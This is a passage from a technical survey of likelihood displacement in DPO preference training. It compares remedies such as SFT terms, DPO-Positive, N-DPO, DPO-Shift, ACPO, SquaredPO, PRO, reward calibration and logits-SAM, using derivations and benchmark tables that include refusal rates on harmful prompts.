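Under plain DPO the weights are equal, so both responses lose probability. The preferred response stops falling when w⁺/w⁻ reaches 1.25, and the dispreferred one starts rising when the ratio passes 1.8. The SFT weight λ therefore has to be between 0.25c and 0.8c. But c shrinks as the margin M grows, so both limits shrink too. With β = 0.1 they are:

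| Margin M | DPO weight c | Smallest λ that protects the preferred response | Largest λ that still lowers the dispreferred one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0067 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |

A weight of 0.02 works at first, but at M = 20 it is twice the upper limit and both responses gain probability. If the gradients never changed, the margin would stop growing at about 26, because beyond that the dispreferred response would gain faster than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues also observed that both responses tended to become more likely in Pythia-2.8B with CPO, a method that includes an SFT term.

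The allowed range is also narrowest where displacement is most likely. If the inner product in the example were 5.8 instead of 5, the ratio would have to lie between 1.45 and 1.55.

Weights from different papers aren't directly comparable, because some implementations average the SFT loss over tokens instead of summing it. For a 200-token response, averaging would raise the smallest useful weight at the start from 0.0125 to 2.5.

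Released models have also used such terms. Pang and colleagues credit the Llama 3 developers, among others, with suggesting one as a remedy for displacement, but confirming that it helped would require comparison with a matched run without the term.

### Penalties on lost probability

An SFT term keeps pushing even when the preferred response is already more likely than it was before training. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when that response falls below its reference probability. Let Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ be the changes in the two log-probabilities relative to the reference model, so that M = Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. The loss is

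−log σ(β × [M − λ × max(0, −Δ⁺)])

While Δ⁺ is negative, the ratio of the weights is 1 + λ. In the example, λ must be between 0.25 and 0.8, and these limits don't change as the margin grows. Once Δ⁺ is positive, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The selective penalty for search agents similarly applies only when useful text loses likelihood.

DPO gave the same loss, 0.616, to three outcomes in which the preferred response's probability went from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.10 or 0.001. With λ = 1, DPO-Positive gave them losses of 0.616, 0.648 and 0.895, so it favoured the outcome in which the probability rose.

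Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, anchor the pair instead of the preferred response. Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

λ × (log [(q⁺ + q⁻) / (q⁺_ref + q⁻_ref)])²

where q is a response's average token probability (a geometric mean). The penalty grows if the sum of the two averages moves in either direction, so it discourages the model from shifting probability to responses outside the pair. Im and colleagues use averages because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny and very sensitive to length. But two responses with averages of 0.8 and 0.7 have a sum of 1.5, which can't be a share of the model's distribution. The penalty therefore keeps the responses' typical token probabilities stable without conserving the pair's actual probability.

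### Anchored models compared on the same data

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with each of these methods, so the results are directly comparable. They chose the settings by performance on AlpacaEval 1, an older version of the main test, AlpacaEval 2. Each cell below gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. After the first row, the benchmark figure is the change from the original model.

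| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18.2%, 64.9 | 18.8%, 68.2 | 4.5%, 61.5 |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.2 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

The anchors protected unrelated abilities more reliably than they improved answers. Eight of the nine anchored runs did better on the benchmarks than DPO. But the SFT term and DPO-Positive produced worse answers than DPO in all models, and only N-DPO improved both measures in every model. N-DPO also adjusts the DPO loss for length. Im and colleagues tested that adjustment without the penalty and got lower AlpacaEval scores, so the penalty seems to contribute.

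The SFT term hurt Llama most, lowering its win rate far below that of the untrained model. One likely reason is that UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so SFT taught a well-tuned model to imitate answers that were often worse than its own. The term also seems to have overwhelmed the preference training. After DPO, Llama ranked 74.7% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly by the change in likelihood per token, but with the SFT term it ranked only 37.7% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

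These benchmark averages can miss damage to narrower skills, such as the drop in sorting accuracy that Yuan found despite an SFT term.

Im and colleagues also found that DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities in Llama by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest single drop in a response was typically about 10. A drop of 10 makes a token 22,000 times less likely, and the whole response too if no other token changes. N-DPO mostly reduced these extreme drops and otherwise left the distribution much as it was under DPO. The large drops help explain why DPO can improve answers while preferred responses lose likelihood. The model may have become unlikely to use a few particular words, while the probabilities of most other words in the response changed much less.

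### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

Raising w⁺ is one way to change the ratio of the weights, and lowering w⁻ is another. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the dispreferred term by a number f below 1:

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ⁺ − fΔ⁻])

The cooling weight for vision-language models has the same form, but it depends on how likely the bad response is, whereas f is constant or follows a fixed schedule. In the example with an inner product of 5, the preferred response's probability stops falling at f = 0.8.

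The paper proves that, compared with a DPO step, this adds an amount proportional to (1 − f) × ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ to the preferred response's log-probability. It also changes the margin in proportion to (1 − f) × (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²), which is usually negative, so the margin usually grows less. In the example, setting f to 0.8 cuts the margin's growth by about a quarter, from 3C to 2.2C. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second expression was negative for 81.7%, so the trade-off applies to most pairs, but not all.

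At f = 0.95, perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so the average token probability was about 22% instead of 5%. But the answers scored no better on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates responses in 80 conversations from 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
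| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

Of the 16 settings of f, including schedules that varied it during training, seven beat DPO in Llama and three in Qwen. With so many settings and a small test, some would probably win by chance. In a separate comparison, a judge favoured DPO-Shift when f was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's preferred response and rated answers partly by how close they came to it, which helps any method that keeps that response likely.

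The most informative run instead strengthened the push against dispreferred responses, giving the negative part of DPO 5% more weight (f = 1.05). Llama soon produced unreadable text. The added weight was the only intended difference from ordinary DPO, so the run is unusually direct evidence that negative updates can ruin a model's output. It also suggests that ordinary DPO was close to failure in this setup.

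Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, vary the multiplier as training proceeds. They define a response's reward as r = βΔ and set a target for the gap that grows with the combined length of the two responses. The multiplier is

α = (r⁺ − 0.1 × combined length) / r⁻

limited to between 0 and 1, and the loss is −log σ(r⁺ − αr⁻). Training treats α as a constant when it computes the gradient.

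For two 50-token responses, the target is 10. If r⁺ is 2 and r⁻ is −4, the gap is 6, which is below the target. The formula gives an α of 2, which the limit reduces to 1, so the push is the same as in DPO. If r⁺ is 4 and r⁻ is −12, the gap is 16, which is above the target, and α is 0.5. In practice, Huang and colleagues kept α between 0.3 and 0.95, so the push on the dispreferred response never disappeared.

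They trained InternVL3 vision-language models on about 320,000 private preference pairs and tested them on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image (higher scores are better).

| Training | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's performance losses to the falling likelihood of preferred responses, which they think makes the model rely on common phrases instead of the image. But in their measurements, preferred responses were still more likely on average after DPO training than before it. The average preferred reward rose early and then declined to about +2, which at β = 0.1 means a log-probability about 20 higher than before training. A penalty that acts only below the reference probability would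 therefore have done little to prevent the model from getting worse at POPE. ACPO ended with a preferred reward of about +10 and a slightly larger gap between the preferred and rejected rewards.

### Why DPO's KL penalty permits displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* explains why the KL penalty behind DPO offers so little protection. The KL divergence is one of a family of measures that have the form

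Σ p_ref(y | x) × f(t), with t = p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)

The KL penalty in DPO corresponds to f(t) = t log t. The table compares this function with the replacement the paper proposes.

| t | DPO: t log t | SquaredPO: ½(log t)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 2.65 |
| 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.24 |

A response contributes least to the KL penalty when its probability is 37% (1/e) of its reference value. This is harmless when the sum covers every response, because if some responses become less likely, others must become more likely, and the total never drops below zero.

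But the paper proves that the DPO loss is the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. With that restricted penalty, the model can move probability to any other response without being penalized, and making the dataset's responses somewhat less likely even reduces the penalty. If at least one response outside the dataset has as high a reward as those in it, the best solution leaves each dataset response, including the preferred one, with at most 37% of its reference probability.

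For any f whose minimum is at some t between 0 and 1, the limit is that t. A fall is therefore guaranteed unless f has its minimum at t = 1 or above. The slope of f must also go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, or the derivation no longer produces a DPO-style loss.

The paper proves that the condition on the minimum is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. Even with a minimum at exactly 1, the theorem shows that the preferred response cannot rise above its reference probability in the restricted problem. The theorem also describes ideal solutions, not the path that training takes. It guarantees a drop of at least 1 in log-probability, while Razin and colleagues measured average drops of 48 and 59, so other mechanisms must account for much of the measured drops.

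### SquaredPO

Using f(t) = ½(log t)² gives the SquaredPO loss:

−log σ(β × [Δ⁺/t⁺ − Δ⁻/t⁻])

It resembles DPO with β replaced by β/t, where each response has its own t. When the preferred response becomes less likely, its value, t⁺, shrinks, so its effective β grows. The paper suggests that this strengthens regularization and pulls the response's probability back towards its reference value.

However, the same factor also applies to the dispreferred response, where it can have the opposite effect. For the three earlier outcomes with identical DPO losses, SquaredPO with β = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.57 when the preferred response's probability doubles, 0.11 when it halves, and almost zero when it falls to 0.001. The worst outcome gets the lowest loss, so the condition on f can't guarantee protection.

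The formula suggests that SquaredPO might also limit displacement because its loss approaches zero after small changes in log-probability. Suppose β is 0.01, the preferred response's log-probability hasn't changed, and the dispreferred response's has fallen by 5. The SquaredPO loss is then about 0.0006, and further drops soon have almost no effect on it. DPO would need a margin of about 740 to reach the same loss. A 50-token response loses about 5 in log-probability when its tokens' probabilities fall by an average of 10%, so training may stop having much effect on a pair quite early. NPO's updates also fade, but SquaredPO's increase sharply first.

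In the paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarize Reddit posts, with β = 0.01. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's.

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one pass through the training data, DPO and SquaredPO performed about equally on summarization and on AlpacaEval 2. With more training, DPO made the summaries much worse and SquaredPO didn't. But an unchanged model would score 50%, so the experiment is better evidence that SquaredPO prevents damage than that it teaches preferences.

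Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. SquaredPO adds no settings to tune, though the implementation limits the effective β to avoid numerical overflow.

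### Restoring the responses that DPO leaves out

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, also trace the problem to a penalty that covers too few responses, but they keep DPO's original divergence. For a single pair, the DPO loss splits exactly into three parts:

−log σ(βM) = −½βM + D(½ ‖ σ(βM)) + log 2

The first part rewards a larger margin. The second part, a KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, penalizes any nonzero margin. The last part is a constant, so the loss still depends only on the margin.

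The second part doesn't use the preference label, so it can also cover responses that nobody has rated. There are too many of these to list, so Guo and colleagues combine all the responses outside the dataset into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation to calculate. The loss treats each comparison between a labelled response and the hyper response as a tie, which penalizes the model if both labelled responses become less likely relative to everything else.

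For long responses, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one both before and after training, so the tie penalty reduces to a penalty on each labelled response's own change in log-probability. Unlike an SFT term, this penalty limits increases in the preferred response's log-probability as well as decreases.

Guo and colleagues tested the method, called PRO, on a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback. They report the best result for each method over a range of β values. PRO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO, and an MT-Bench score of 6.1, compared with 5.5. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO scored 19.2. Their scores on three other benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. In a separate experiment with Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, DPO's answers grew much longer during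 training and their win rate fell, while the length and win rate of PRO's answers stayed steady.

PRO adds a weight, α, on the second part of the loss, and α can need careful tuning when good examples are scarce. Guo and colleagues labelled single responses as good or bad and then discarded 99% of the good ones. With the β that had worked best on the full data, PRO's answers won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses and contained many repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 lifted the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% with the full dataset. Discarding 99% of the bad responses instead did much less harm, with a win rate of 48.9% before any retuning.

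### Rebalancing the two gradients during training

A fixed SFT weight or multiplier can't suit a whole run, because the best ratio of w⁺ to w⁻ keeps changing. Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, adjusts the ratio at every step. It aims for

w⁺/w⁻ = ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖

which is the midpoint of the allowed range on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier example, the gradient lengths are 2 and 3, so the target is 1.5. The method multiplies DPO's weight on the preferred response by about 1.22 and its weight on the dispreferred response by 0.82. The preferred response then gains 0.8C instead of losing C, and the dispreferred one loses 1.2C instead of 4C. The margin still grows, but by 2C instead of 3C.

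Measuring both gradients in full would take too much compute, so Chen and colleagues estimate their lengths from the last trainable layer and smooth the estimates over time. This increased training time from 11 to 11.4 hours for Mistral-7B with small adapter modules, and from 50 to 59 minutes for full fine-tuning of Pythia-410M.

Reward calibration usually moved training towards the intended pattern, in which the dispreferred response loses probability and the preferred one doesn't. Judging by benchmark scores, it looks more useful for preventing failed runs than for improving successful ones. In Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated DPO run had evidently failed, since it scored 22.7% on ARC, a science test, which is about chance. Another method, DDRO, scored identically to DPO on three of the benchmarks before calibration, which also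 suggests that both models had broken down. Four of the other five methods averaged 36.2 to 36.4 without calibration and barely changed with it. In Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had trained normally, calibration raised its average from 44.8 to 45.3.

### Sharpness-aware training on the output layer

Luo and colleagues leave the DPO loss alone and change where training measures its gradient. Each step of their method, logits-SAM, works as follows:

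1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the unembeddings.
2. Move the unembeddings a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient for the whole model at that point.
4. Restore the original unembeddings and apply the new gradient.

In Luo and colleagues' analysis of squeezing, this changes the factor by which the residual grows under a negative update from about 1 + sk to about 1 + s(k − bk²), where s is the step size, k is the curvature and b grows with ρ. The correction slows growth most where curvature is high, which is where squeezing is fastest. Their analysis, like the original, assumes fixed hidden embeddings, but they also saw the predicted changes in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. Preferred responses became more likely than under standard training, and the model's most confident responses stopped gaining probability.

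Because step 2 affects only the output layer, the method added 2–3% to training time, whereas standard sharpness-aware training nearly doubles it. In Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, the method raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 19.0% to 23.1% and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 13.1% to 13.9%. Setting the distance ρ too high can make results worse than ordinary DPO. On Reddit summaries, Pythia-2.8B beat the human-preferred summary 34.8% of the time with ordinary DPO, 36.6% with ρ = 0.0001 and 29.9% with ρ = 0.001.

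Luo and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, using the same kind of on-policy pairs. For the filtered runs, they used CHES scores to remove half of the pairs.

| Training | Refusal rate, training prompts | Refusal rate, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
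| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Ordinary DPO did far less damage here than in the original experiment, where the refusal rate on training prompts fell to 54.8%. The severity of the problem therefore depends on the training setup. The test rates correspond to only 65 prompts, on which DPO lost one refusal and logits-SAM gained two. Combining logits-SAM with filtering gained ten, more than the two methods gained separately. Changing the update and choosing better pairs may address different parts of the problem, though a single small test can't establish that.
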